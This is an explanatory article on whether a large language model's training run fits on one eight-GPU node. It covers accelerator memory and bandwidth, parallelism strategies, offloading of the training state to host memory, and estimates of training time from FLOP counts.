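# Training a large language model on one node: how many accelerators can share a host, and when a run must spread across several

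## What a node is and what its accelerators share

A large language model is a list of billions of numbers, or trillions in the largest models, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts the next word of a text well. Ordinary processors are far too slow for this, so developers use accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

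A node is a host computer and the accelerators it supplies with data and instructions. In 2026, a node usually holds eight GPUs. The best-known models are trained on clusters of thousands of nodes, but small models, research prototypes and adaptations of existing models are often trained on one. Denneman reports in *Understanding Multi-GPU Topologies Within a Single Host* that many AI teams prefer a single server because it keeps the network simple and makes deployment easier.

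The training runs one node can handle depend mostly on how much memory it has and how fast data moves between its parts.

### Inside an eight-GPU server

NVIDIA sells the GPUs for such a server on a single circuit board of eight, and server makers build the rest of the machine around it. The HGX B300 is a current board. NVIDIA's reference design for B300 servers gives the parts and speeds, and a user guide (NVIDIA, 2025) describes the DGX B300, NVIDIA's own version of the machine.

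Each GPU has its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM), packaged beside the processor, and works fastest on data stored there. A B300 has 288 GB of HBM, which it can read at up to 8 TB/s. The node's eight GPUs have 2.3 TB in total.

The host has two CPUs, which run the operating system, prepare the training data and launch work on the GPUs. The CPUs have their own ordinary memory, called host memory. The reference design specifies at least 2 TB of it, with at least 500 GB/s of bandwidth. Host memory used to be much larger than accelerator memory. The older DGX H100 has 2 TB on the host and 640 GB on its GPUs, according to NVIDIA's parts list. The DGX B300 also comes with 2 TB, slightly less than its GPUs hold, though a buyer can raise it to 4 TB.

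PCI Express (PCIe), the general-purpose wiring inside a server, connects the GPUs to the host. The B300 board has eight fifth-generation PCIe links, each 16 lanes wide, and each link carries 64 GB/s in each direction.

NVLink is NVIDIA's dedicated connection between GPUs, rated at 1.8 TB/s for each B300. In the DGX B300, the links run into two switch chips called NVSwitches, so any GPU can reach any other at full speed regardless of traffic among the rest.

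Eight network cards, one per GPU, connect the server to other servers over InfiniBand or Ethernet at up to 800 Gb/s each. In the DGX B300, the cards attach directly to the GPUs, so data sent to another server does not have to pass through host memory.

These ratings are hard to compare as printed, because, as Denneman points out, vendors count differently. The NVLink figure adds up both directions, so a B300 can send at 0.9 TB/s while it receives at the same rate. Makers rate network cards in bits, one way, and 800 Gb/s comes to 100 GB/s. On a common footing the peak rates for one B300 look like this:

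| Path | Peak rate, one way | Time to move 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| GPU to its own memory | 8 TB/s | 0.01 s |
| GPU to another GPU in the server, over NVLink | 0.9 TB/s | 0.11 s |
| GPU to another server, over its network card | 0.1 TB/s | 1 s |
| GPU to host memory, over PCIe | 0.064 TB/s | 1.6 s |

Bandwidth falls by a factor of about nine between a GPU's own memory and a neighbour's, and by roughly nine again between a neighbour's memory and another server. As the last row shows, a B300 can exchange data with a GPU in a different machine faster than it can read the memory of its own host. A wider PCIe link alone would not fix this, because eight GPUs sharing 500 GB/s of host memory bandwidth get only about 63 GB/s each.

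The next generation widens some of these gaps. NVIDIA lists its Rubin GPU, now ramping into full production, at 22 TB/s to its own memory, about three times the B300 figure, and 3.6 TB/s over NVLink, twice the B300 figure. The eight-GPU Rubin server has the same network bandwidth as the B300 server, so NVLink goes from nine times the network's bandwidth to eighteen times.

The accelerators in a node share the CPUs, the host memory, the drives and the NVLink connection, but each has its own fast memory. This fast memory totals 2.3 TB across the node. A GPU can address a neighbour's memory over NVLink, but Denneman stresses that the hardware still has separate memories. Data that a GPU fetches from a neighbour arrives at the NVLink rate.

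Some eight-GPU servers, such as the machines with eight H200 cards that Denneman describes, use NVLink only within two groups of four GPUs. Data moving between the groups travels over PCIe to the nearest CPU, across the link between the two CPUs, and over PCIe again to the other GPU, competing with storage and memory traffic. This path is a bottleneck for a model that spans all eight GPUs, so the number of GPUs isn't enough to judge a server by.

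### One node, or one domain

"One node" has an obvious meaning for the B300 server but not for larger machines, because NVLink now extends beyond a single computer.

In its guide to NVLink across several machines, NVIDIA defines a node as "an OS instance with at least one GPU" and an NVLink domain as a set of nodes that can communicate over NVLink. A B300 server, which has eight GPUs, is one node and also one complete domain. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs on 18 trays, with four GPUs and two CPUs per tray. Each of these trays runs a single operating system, according to NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*, while nine trays of switches link all 72 GPUs over NVLink. The rack is therefore one domain made of 18 nodes.

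Most descriptions of these racks emphasize the whole rack over its 18 computers. In the user guide for the GB200 rack, NVIDIA defines "the system" as the whole rack. For the later GB300 version, NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* describes how the 72 GPUs function as "a single multi-GPU unit of compute", and Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes the 72 GPUs of the newest rack as behaving like one accelerator. In this loose sense, "one node" means everything that the fast interconnect reaches. The description is fair for bandwidth, because a GB300 has the same 1.8 TB/s of NVLink to a GPU sixteen trays away as to one on its own tray.

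Strictly speaking, there are still 18 machines, and software has to treat them as separate. According to NVIDIA's guide, a process that shares GPU memory with other nodes first allocates the memory and obtains a handle, a token that identifies the block. It passes the handle to its partner processes on the other nodes, whose GPU drivers import the memory and map it so that later reads and writes travel over NVLink. A separate service, which must already be running on the nodes, arranges permissions between the operating systems over the ordinary network. If it was not started properly, NVLink jobs that span nodes fail. None of this is needed inside one eight-GPU server.

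"Node" is used in two senses, which need separate names. A node is one operating-system instance with its CPUs, host memory and attached accelerators. A scale-up domain is a set of accelerators joined by a very fast interconnect such as NVLink, whether that is four GPUs inside a server or 72 across a rack. The scale-out network is the slower network, InfiniBand or Ethernet, that connects these domains. NVIDIA uses "scale-up" and "scale-out" in the same way. Whether a model can train on one node is a separate question from whether it can train in one domain, because a model that is too big for the node may still fit comfortably in the domain.

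### What a training step does

Training repeats one step many times. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) follows a small version of GPT-2, with about 128 million parameters, through that step on a single GPU with 48 GB of memory.

The training text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, the tokens go through the model's layers in order, and each layer turns its input into a new set of numbers, called activations. The model then predicts the next token at every position, and a single number, the loss, measures how wrong the predictions were. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and calculates each parameter's gradient, which is how the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. In the optimizer update, a rule called the optimizer uses the gradients to change every parameter slightly in the direction that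 lowers the loss.

A GPU rarely has enough memory to process a whole batch at once. In this example, it could process a mini-batch of 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 32,768 tokens, while the full batch was 524,288 tokens. So the GPU ran the forward and backward passes 16 times, added up the gradients, and updated the parameters once. At the measured 105,000 tokens per second, one step took about five seconds.

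Training keeps the weights in memory throughout, along with the values that the optimizer stores for every parameter from one step to the next, typically running averages of past gradients. The gradients also need as much room as the model itself. These three make up the training state, which grows with the number of parameters. Memory must also hold activations from the forward pass, because the backward pass needs them. Their size depends on how much text the GPU processes at once. According to Avesani and colleagues, the total is often four to ten times the size of the weights alone, so a model that runs easily on a machine may be impossible to train there.

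### Four ways to divide the work

There are four basic ways to split a training step across several accelerators, and they differ greatly in how much the accelerators must communicate.

Data parallelism gives every GPU a full copy of the model and a different share of the batch. Each GPU computes gradients from its share, and the GPUs then combine their gradients so that every copy makes the same update. They do this with an AllReduce, which sums numbers across a group and sends the result to every member. AllReduce is a collective operation, so no GPU can finish it until all have taken part. Plain data parallelism speeds up training but doesn't help when a model is too large for one GPU, since each GPU still holds the whole model. Variants such as ZeRO-3 also split the training state across the GPUs, but generate about one and a half times as much traffic.

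Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different GPUs. Each GPU runs its layers and passes the activations to the next, and in the backward pass the gradients of those activations travel in the opposite direction. Only GPUs with adjacent layers exchange data. Some GPUs sit idle, since the last one cannot start until activations reach it. Real systems split the mini-batch into smaller pieces so that several GPUs can work at once, which changes when data is transferred but not the total amount.

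Tensor parallelism splits the matrix multiplications inside each layer across GPUs, which must combine their partial results before continuing. This normally takes two AllReduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to one or a few of them. The experts sit on different GPUs, so tokens have to travel to their experts and back. Each trip is an all-to-all exchange, in which every GPU sends data to every other. Each such layer needs two of these exchanges in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

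Avesani and colleagues calculate the exchanges for their small model on eight GPUs. For expert parallelism, they assume mini-batches of the same size, one expert per token, and tokens spread evenly across the GPUs.

| Form | What the GPUs exchange | How often | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | gradients of the whole model | once per step | 256 MB |
| Pipeline | activations and their gradients, between neighbours | twice per mini-batch at each boundary | 50 MB |
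| Tensor | activations, across the whole group | four times per layer, per mini-batch | 50 MB |
| Expert | token activations, from every GPU to every other | four times per mixture-of-experts layer, per mini-batch | 44 MB sent by each GPU |

The frequency column matters more than the sizes. With twelve layers and sixteen mini-batches per step, tensor parallelism needs 768 AllReduces per step, while data parallelism needs one. During the forward pass, tensor parallelism requires an AllReduce every 1.5 milliseconds.

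Comparing these numbers with the B300's bandwidths shows what each kind of link can support. In the usual ring method, where the GPUs pass pieces of the data around a circle, each of eight GPUs sends 1.75 times the payload, or about 88 MB for one tensor-parallel exchange. At peak rates that takes 0.1 milliseconds over NVLink and 0.9 over the network card. With 1.5 milliseconds of computing between exchanges, the NVLink time is tolerable but the network time is far too long. The single data-parallel exchange takes about 4.5 milliseconds even over the network, which adds little to a step with some 600 milliseconds of computing. These estimates are rough, and they understate how much the network would slow a B300, because the computing times come from a much slower GPU and a B300 would reach each exchange sooner.

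Large runs, which combine several forms of parallelism, therefore commonly keep tensor parallelism inside a node or another fast domain and use pipeline and data parallelism across the slower links.

To train a model on one node, the training state must fit in the node's memory with room left for activations, and the run must finish in weeks rather than decades. A run that is too big or too slow needs more accelerators, which can come from the same node if it has physical room for them, or from neighbouring nodes if a scale-up domain connects them. Each added accelerator contributes less than its full speed because it spends part of its time waiting for the others. When these options run out, the run has to spread over the scale-out network, and its speed then depends on how much of the new hardware's time is lost to communication.

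## Check whether the training state fits in memory

The quickest way to rule out a single node is to add up the memory that training needs, starting with the training state, because a developer can shrink the activations by giving up some speed.

### Bytes per parameter

Most large models train with Adam, an optimizer that keeps two running averages, called moments, for every parameter. One averages the parameter's recent gradients and the other averages their squares. In mixed-precision training, the GPU runs the forward and backward passes on 16-bit numbers, which it can multiply faster, while the optimizer keeps its moments in 32 bits. Each parameter then takes 12 bytes, with 2 for the weight, 2 for the gradient and 8 for the two moments.

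Many training systems also keep a 32-bit master copy of every weight, because a single update is often too small to change a 16-bit number and could be lost in rounding. The copy adds 4 bytes per parameter, or 280 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters (70B). *ZeRO-Offload* (Ren, Rajbhandari and colleagues, 2021) therefore counts 16 bytes per parameter in total. *ZeRO-Infinity* (Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues, 2021) counts 20, because it includes a 32-bit copy of the gradients as well. The total depends on which copies the training software keeps, so it's worth checking.

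At 12 to 16 bytes per parameter, the training state takes 84 to 112 GB for a 7B model, 840 GB to 1.1 TB for a 70B model, and 12 to 16 TB for a model with a trillion parameters (1T). Dividing a machine's total accelerator memory by the bytes per parameter gives the largest model whose training state would fit if nothing else were in memory. The Rubin capacities come from the preliminary specifications in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin datasheet.

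| Machine | Accelerator memory | Largest model at 16 bytes | Largest model at 12 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 80 GB GPU | 80 GB | 5B | 6.7B |
| Eight 80 GB GPUs | 640 GB | 40B | 53B |
| Eight Rubin GPUs | 2.3 TB | 144B | 192B |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack (72 GPUs) | 20.7 TB | 1.3T | 1.7T |

The 7B model is too big for one 80 GB GPU but fits easily on eight. The 70B model does not fit on eight 80 GB GPUs by either count, but it takes up less than half the memory of eight Rubin GPUs. A Rubin GPU has the same 288 GB as the older B300, so moving from an eight-GPU B300 server to an eight-GPU Rubin server speeds up training but does not make room for a larger model.

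The trillion-parameter model fits only in the rack, so it would need a whole scale-up domain, not one node. A mixture-of-experts model needs as much memory as a dense model with the same number of parameters, because all of its experts have to be in memory. NVIDIA bases one of its training projections for the rack on a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters, whose state would fill six to eight racks.

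### Room for activations

A real run cannot reach the ceilings in the table, because activations and communication buffers also take up memory. In *Bandwidth Characterization of DeepSpeed on Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024), Hanindhito, Patel and John measured the gap on a server with four 40 GB GPUs. At 16 bytes per parameter, its 160 GB should hold a 10B model. The largest they could train was 6.6B, using ZeRO-3 to split the training state across the GPUs, so the state filled about two thirds of the memory. With plain data parallelism, the limit was 1.4B. If the two-thirds share carried over, eight 80 GB GPUs would hold about 26B and eight Rubin GPUs about 95B. But the share depends on the workload, and these tests used short sequences of 256 tokens.

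With longer sequences, activations can take more memory than the training state. *SuperOffload* (Lian, Ruwase and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 7B model with 112 GB of training state, which needs 2 TB for activations when it trains on a sequence of a million tokens. Activations can also exceed the state with sequences of ordinary length. For a 100B model and a batch of such sequences, Rajbhandari and colleagues put the activations at about 2 TB, slightly more than the state.

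If the activations don't fit in memory, the simplest remedy is to shrink the mini-batch, but it can't go below one sequence. The other remedy is activation checkpointing, also called recomputation, which discards most of the activations and recalculates them when they are needed. In the forward pass, the GPU saves only the input to each layer, or to each group of a few layers. In the backward pass, it reruns each layer or group from its saved input to recover the missing activations, uses them to calculate gradients, and discards them again.

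The saved inputs take up little room. Each one holds a single 16-bit number per token for each unit of the model's width, so the total in bytes is

2 × tokens × width × layers ÷ layers between checkpoints.

By this formula, checkpointing every layer of a 7B model with the dimensions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers, each 3,584 wide) would take 200 GB for a million-token sequence. That is a tenth of the 2 TB in the earlier example but still more than the training state. The GPU also needs memory for the segment it is recomputing. For a trillion-parameter model, Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that checkpoints reduce stored activations from about 7 TB to 0.2 TB.

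Recomputation adds a forward pass to each step. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so the extra pass adds a third to the work. That should lower throughput by a quarter, but Lian and colleagues put the typical drop at about a third.

### Moving the training state to the host

A training state that is too big for the accelerators' memory may still fit in the node. Offloading keeps some or all of the state in host memory or on the node's solid-state drives, and moves it to the accelerators when needed.

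ZeRO-Offload (Ren et al., 2021) kept only the 16-bit weights on the GPU. It moved the gradients, moments and master weights to host memory and ran the optimizer update on the CPU. Ren and colleagues reasoned that a CPU can manage the update because its work grows only with model size, whereas the work in the forward and backward passes grows with model size times batch size and is far too much for a CPU. Each step transferred only the 16-bit gradients to the host and the updated 16-bit weights back to the GPU, a total of 4 bytes per parameter.

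ZeRO-Offload reduced the GPU's share of the training state from 16 bytes per parameter to 2 by keeping the rest in host memory. Ren and colleagues used it to train a 13B model on a single V100, an older NVIDIA GPU with 32 GB, where ordinary software could train about 1.4B. On a DGX-2, a server with 16 of these GPUs, they reached 70B by adding tensor parallelism. The weights still had to fit in GPU memory.

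ZeRO-Infinity, published a few months later, removed that limit by moving the weights out of GPU memory too, to host memory or to the drives. Rajbhandari and colleagues used the 28 TB of drives in a DGX-2 to fine-tune a model with a trillion parameters on this one server. (Fine-tuning continues to train an existing model on a smaller, specialized set of texts.) The drawback was lower bandwidth. When all 16 GPUs read at once, each got about 3 GB/s from host memory and 1.6 GB/s from the drives, compared with at least 600 GB/s from its own memory.

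Hanindhito and colleagues, who did not help develop these systems, measured how much that slows training. Their four-GPU server trained a small model that fitted in GPU memory at 438 trillion floating-point operations per second (TFLOP/s). With host memory and two drives, it could train a 33.3B model, five times as large as the biggest that fitted on the GPUs, but at 37 TFLOP/s. Adding two more drives and carefully assigning drives to GPUs raised the speed to 65 TFLOP/s.

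They also found that one server with host offloading trained an 11.4B model 58% faster than two servers did with Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's library for splitting models across GPUs. This is weak evidence for staying on one node, because Megatron-LM was running tensor parallelism across the network between the servers. When the same two servers ran ZeRO-3 without offloading, they trained a larger, 13.5B model at more than twice the speed of the single server.

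### Streaming one layer at a time

Both of these older systems treat the GPU as the model's home and the host as overflow space. Yuan, Sun and Ye (2026), in *Horizon-LM*, reversed the roles. The whole training state lives in host memory, and the GPU holds only the layers it is working on. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MegaTrain*, describe the same design again. The two papers share three authors and most of their measurements, so they count as one body of evidence. A training step in MegaTrain goes as follows:

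1. The host sends the first layer's weights to a buffer on the GPU. While the GPU computes that layer, the second layer's weights arrive in another buffer.
2. The GPU finishes the layer, drops its weights and moves on to the next. It saves activations only at every few layers.
3. After the last layer, the GPU calculates the loss and starts on the backward pass, taking the layers in blocks from the end. It streams in a block's weights, recomputes the block's activations from the saved checkpoint, and then goes through the block in reverse to calculate gradients.
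4. Each layer's gradients go back to the host as soon as they are ready, which frees their space on the GPU.
5. The CPU applies the Adam update to the weights and moments in host memory.

The CPU does the update because Adam needs little arithmetic but has to access the entire state. Updating on the GPU would require moving the moments there and back at every step.

With this design, the memory needed on the GPU depends on the widest layer and the spacing of the checkpoints. The number of layers has almost no effect. When Yuan and colleagues went from 28 layers (7.6B parameters) to 180 (43B) of the same width, the GPU memory allocated for the model stayed at 3.83 GB and throughput fell by only a fifth. Making the layers five times as wide raised the allocation to 54 GB.

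### Why the transfers must hide behind computation

Streaming works only if the GPU computes while the data moves. Otherwise the GPU spends much of its time waiting for the link to the host.

Suppose a layer has P parameters and the GPU is processing T tokens at once. Moving the layer's 16-bit weights over a link with bandwidth B takes 2P/B seconds. The forward pass needs about two operations per parameter per token, so a GPU that performs F operations per second computes the layer in 2TP/F seconds. The next layer's weights arrive in time if

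2P/B ≤ 2TP/F, or T ≥ F/B.

The layer size cancels out, leaving the number of tokens the GPU processes at once. Lian and colleagues use the same quantities to estimate efficiency. The table gives the formula's results for several GPUs at their peak 16-bit speeds.

| GPU | Peak speed | Bandwidth from the host, one way | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 on a PCIe 4.0 link | 312 TFLOP/s | 26 GB/s | 12,000 |
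| GH200, with CPU and GPU in one package | 990 TFLOP/s | 450 GB/s | 2,200 |
| Rubin in the NVL72 rack | 4,000 TFLOP/s | about 450 GB/s | 8,900 |
| Rubin in an eight-GPU server with one Vera CPU | 4,000 TFLOP/s | at most 150 GB/s | 27,000 |

The A100 row uses the bandwidth Yuan and colleagues report in practice. For the rack, the figure assumes that NVIDIA's rating for the CPU link is the sum of both directions, as its NVLink ratings are. In the eight-GPU server, all the GPUs share one CPU's 1.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Rubin does arithmetic about four times as fast as a GH200, but its link to the host is no faster, so it needs much larger batches to stay busy.

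MegaTrain is well above the threshold. On a GH200, it processed 158 sequences of about a thousand tokens at once, or 163,000 tokens in total, because the weights no longer take up GPU memory, which leaves room for activations. According to Lian and colleagues, a system that keeps a large model on the GPU often has room for only one or two sequences. At that batch size, computation would no longer hide the transfer time.

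Yuan, Sun and Ye point out that the condition has to hold for each layer separately. Some layers fail it, such as the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers. It is large but needs very little computation, so the GPU finishes it long before the next weights arrive. MemFerry, the system Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026) present in *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation*, gets around this by having the GPU compute such layers directly on the data in host memory while the link carries the weights of other layers.

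The second buffer in step 1 lets transfers and computing overlap. When Yuan and colleagues removed it, MegaTrain's throughput fell 31%, from 266 to 183 TFLOP/s. Removing the pool of host buffers that receives the gradients reduced throughput by only about 3%.

A fast link does not solve the problem by itself. When Lian and colleagues ran ZeRO-Offload on a GH200, the GPU sat idle for 40 to 50% of each step, waiting for updated weights. The CPU could not start the update until every gradient had arrived, because it had to check the gradients as a whole for errors and excessive size. Their own system, SuperOffload, starts the update early and undoes it in the rare cases when the check fails. It ran about twice as fast as ZeRO-Offload on average and trained models of up to 25 billion parameters on one GH200. It was also up to 67% faster than training entirely on the GPU, partly because the freed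 memory made recomputation unnecessary.

### What a single GPU has trained

In MegaTrain, Yuan and colleagues trained models of up to 120B parameters on one H200, a GPU with 141 GB of its own memory, attached to 1.5 TB of host memory. At 12 bytes per parameter, the training state of a 120B model is about ten times the GPU's memory.

Most of the MegaTrain speed comparisons used a GH200, which has 96 GB of GPU memory and 480 GB of host memory. On a 14B-parameter model, MegaTrain sustained 264 TFLOP/s, 1.84 times the speed of ZeRO-3 with offloading. At 32B parameters, it ran at over 250 TFLOP/s, while the competing systems ran out of memory. The gap was wider on an older server with an A100 and a PCIe link, where MegaTrain reached 122 TFLOP/s at 14B and ZeRO-3 reached 10.

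Streaming is slower when a model fits on the GPU with room to spare, so a developer has little reason to use it there. In tests with small four-layer models, PyTorch's sharded training ran at 501 TFLOP/s against MegaTrain's 406. PyTorch kept a small lead until the layers were more than three times as wide, and ran out of memory soon after that.

These tests were also fine-tuning. Yuan and colleagues trained existing models on part of a set of 395,000 math problems. At 7B, the model trained with MegaTrain answered 88.99% of the held-out problems correctly, compared with 88.91% for ordinary training on the GPU, and the 14B results were just as close to those of the other offloading systems. They give no such comparison for the 72B and 120B models. The paper's title includes "full precision", but the weights are 16-bit and the 12-byte layout has no 32-bit master copy. Rounding errors that are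 harmless in a short fine-tuning run could matter in pretraining, which takes much longer.

### When host memory runs out

Streaming moves the limit from GPU memory to host memory. A 120B model at 12 bytes per parameter needs 1.44 TB, nearly all of the 1.5 TB in the H200 server. MegaTrain may need a little less. The 43B model in the layer-stacking test used 418 GB, or about 10 bytes per parameter, probably because the CPU uses and discards each layer's gradients soon after they arrive. Other software needs much more. PyTorch's offloading had used 518 GB for a 20.7B model, or 25 bytes per parameter, when it ran out of memory.

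Yuan, Sun and Ye put the minimum host memory at 1.2 TB for a 100B model and 3.6 TB for a 300B model. Most servers have less than 3.6 TB. Host memory is typically only about twice the combined GPU memory, according to *MLP-Offload* (2025), a paper on offloading to drives. The optimizer's values for a large model therefore spill onto storage that is orders of magnitude slower.

The ratio of host memory to GPU memory is worse in the newest eight-GPU servers. NVIDIA's eight-GPU Rubin server with a Vera CPU has 1.5 TB of host memory, less than the 2.3 TB on its GPUs. If the training state could fill all of both, the ceiling would rise from 144B to about 240B parameters at 16 bytes each, less than a factor of two. The single-GPU results came from machines where one GPU could draw on five to ten times its own memory. A buyer who plans to offload should therefore look at host memory first. With the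 4 TB option of the DGX B300, the combined ceiling would be about 390B.

A rack has more memory. The Vera Rubin NVL72 has 54 TB of host memory, about 2.6 times its accelerator memory. Together, the two could hold the training state of a model with 4.7 trillion parameters at 16 bytes per parameter, but the memory is spread over separate nodes. Some newer domains are designed to share host memory. In Huawei's CloudMatrix384, one fast network joins 384 accelerators and 192 CPUs, and an accelerator can reach memory attached to other CPUs as well as its own.

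Yao and colleagues tested a modest version of this idea on one eight-accelerator node of a CloudMatrix384, where the links between accelerators have spare capacity but the link from the host to each accelerator is a bottleneck. Their system sends part of the data directly to the accelerator that needs it and the rest through a neighbouring accelerator, splitting the data so that both parts arrive at the same time. It sends small transfers only by the direct route, because the detour would delay them. For a 16 MB transfer, bandwidth rose from about 53 GB/s to 86 GB/s.

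The effect on training was much smaller. On a 13B model, the time per step fell by up to 20.7% compared with DeepSpeed, the Microsoft library that includes ZeRO-Offload. Compared with MemFerry without the second path, it fell by only about 4%, because MemFerry already ran most of the transfers during computation. Four of the eight accelerators only forwarded data to the four that were training, and training on all eight would very likely have been a better use of them. The experiment used a single node, so it tested faster access to host memory but not how well a run could use the memory of other nodes.

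### What a pass or a fail means

A model that fails the memory check usually cannot train practically on one node. A trillion-parameter model, for example, can train on an eight-GPU server only if most of its state sits on drives, and the GPUs then spend nearly all their time waiting. A model that needs less than twice the available memory may still fit after the developer turns on recomputation, shrinks the mini-batch or moves the optimizer's values to the host.

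Passing the memory check is much weaker evidence than failing it, because a run that fits in memory may still be too slow. In the tests on a GH200, MegaTrain trained a 7B model at about 6,000 tokens per second. That is fast enough to fine-tune on a few hundred million tokens in a day, but pretraining the same model on a trillion tokens would take more than five years.

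## Check whether the run would finish in time

Before renting any hardware, a developer can estimate a run's duration from the arithmetic it needs, the node's peak speed, and the share of that peak the software reaches.

### Counting the arithmetic

Training a language model takes about

6 × parameters × tokens

floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The token count includes repeats, so a run that goes through the same text three times counts it three times.

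The 6 comes from the matrix multiplications that make up most of a training step. The forward pass takes two operations per parameter per token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes four because it calculates gradients for both the weights and the activations. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, explains this count.

The rule leaves out attention, the step that combines each token with information from the tokens before it. OpenAI's researchers ignored it because it typically took less than 10% of the compute in the models they studied. Its share grows with sequence length because each token has more earlier tokens to process. Attention adds roughly 6 × layers × width × sequence length operations per token. For Qwen2.5-7B, that adds about 1% to the rule's estimate at 1,000 tokens per sequence and about 40% at 32,000.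 The rule is accurate enough at ordinary lengths. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) counted the operations component by component for models of several sizes, and its totals differed little from the rule's.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the parameter count in the rule should include only the active parameters, the ones a single token passes through. DeepSeek V3 has 671B parameters, of which 37B are active, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B has 21B, of which 3.6B are active (Digital Applied, 2026). DeepSeek V3 therefore needs about as much arithmetic per token as a dense 37B model, but its training state takes up 18 times as much memory.

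### How much of the peak a run reaches

The training time is

FLOP ÷ (accelerators × peak FLOP/s × utilisation),

where utilisation is the share of the peak that the run achieves. Developers measure it by multiplying a run's tokens per second by 6 × parameters and dividing by the hardware's peak. Some training software displays it during the run. Before a run starts, the estimate has to borrow a figure from a similar one.

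No run reaches 100% utilisation. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (Kundu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) identifies memory access and network communication as the limits on speed besides arithmetic speed. Large matrix multiplications keep the arithmetic units busy, but steps such as normalization do little arithmetic on each byte they read, so the GPU spends most of its time during those steps waiting for memory. Recomputation would also lower a run's utilisation, for example from 50% to about 38%, because the rule does not count the extra forward pass.

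Few developers of small models publish their utilisation, but anyone can work it out from a model's size, token count and training time. Four runs on single eight-GPU nodes give a range. In 2023, Microsoft researchers trained phi-1, a model that writes Python code, in four days on eight A100s. A year later, Andrej Karpathy used his program llm.c to reproduce the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes (Willison, 2024). *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) gives the figures for a model trained on rented B200s and for one trained with *nanochat*, Karpathy's later software for training on a single node.

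| Run | Parameters | Tokens | GPUs | Time | Cost | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | 1.3B | about 50B | 8 A100 | 4 days | – | 45% |
| GPT-2 in llm.c | 124M | 10B | 8 A100 | 1.5 hours | $20 | 55% |
| nanochat model | 561M | 11.2B | 8 H100 | about 3 hours | about $72 | 44% |
| Vergnes's model | 3.8B | 65.3B | 8 B200 | 43 hours | $998 | about 50% |

The nanochat cost assumes $3 per GPU-hour, the price Karpathy uses. These models are all small and fit comfortably on their GPUs, and assuming 40% of peak throughput is slightly cautious for them. That figure would be too high for a run that streams its weights from the host. MegaTrain, for instance, reached 264 TFLOP/s on a GH200, which was 27% of the peak.

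The peak speed needs checking, because vendors often list one that training can't reach. An H100 peaks at about 990 TFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. NVIDIA's datasheet lists 1,979, which assumes sparsity, a feature that skips half of the multiplications when half of the weights are zeros in a particular pattern. Ordinary training doesn't produce that pattern. The datasheet's 8-bit figure of 3,958 TFLOP/s also assumes sparsity, and NVIDIA uses it to advertise 32 petaFLOP/s (32,000 TFLOP/s) for the DGX H100, which has eight of these chips. Using that total in the formula for a 16-bit run would give a quarter of the true time.

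Low-precision peaks do apply to runs that train in low precision, which has become practical. *Speedrunning GPT3* describes CloverLM, a 4B model trained in a 4-bit format that came close to GPT-3's accuracy on multiple-choice tests. The main run cost $5,600 to $10,000 and took about 1,600 GPU-hours on B300s, equivalent to about 200 hours on one eight-GPU node.

### What one node can train in 90 days

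Eight H100s at 40% utilisation deliver 8 × 990 TFLOP/s × 0.4, or about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so the node can perform about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP in that time.

The size of the model this much compute can train depends on how many tokens each parameter needs. The usual starting point is DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), often called the Chinchilla paper, which estimated the combination of model size and token count that gives the best model for a fixed amount of compute. One of its methods gave 20 billion tokens for a 1B model and 219.5 billion for a 10B model, or roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Training N parameters on 20N tokens takes about 120N² FLOP. Setting this equal to 2.5 × 10²² gives N ≈ 14 billion, trained on about 290 billion tokens.

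Another method in the same paper gave 410 billion tokens for the 10B model. That run would need 2.46 × 10²² FLOP, almost exactly what the node delivers in 90 days. So even by the Chinchilla estimates, the largest model the node could train in that time is somewhere between 10B and 14B.

Developers of small models now train far past that point. The Chinchilla ratio gives the best model for a given training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of using the model afterward. A company that expects millions of users would rather train a small model on a lot of text, since each answer then costs less to generate. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, lists the size and token count of several recent models. The table shows how long training some of them would take on the same node, and adds the largest Llama 3 model, which Meta trained on 15.6 trillion tokens.

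| Model | Tokens | FLOP | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DatologyAI 3B | 1T | 1.8 × 10²² | 66 days |
| DatologyAI 8B | 1T | 4.8 × 10²² | 175 days |
| SmolLM3 3B | 11T | 2.0 × 10²³ | 2 years |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 36T | 3.7 × 10²³ | 3.7 years |
| Llama 3 8B | 15T | 7.2 × 10²³ | 7.2 years |
| Qwen3 8B | 36T | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 17 years |
| Llama 3 405B | 15.6T | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380 years |

The training state of Llama 3 8B takes 96 to 128 GB, which fits on two of the node's eight GPUs. The training state of Qwen3 1.7B fits on one GPU and leaves most of that GPU's memory free, but the run would still take nearly four years.

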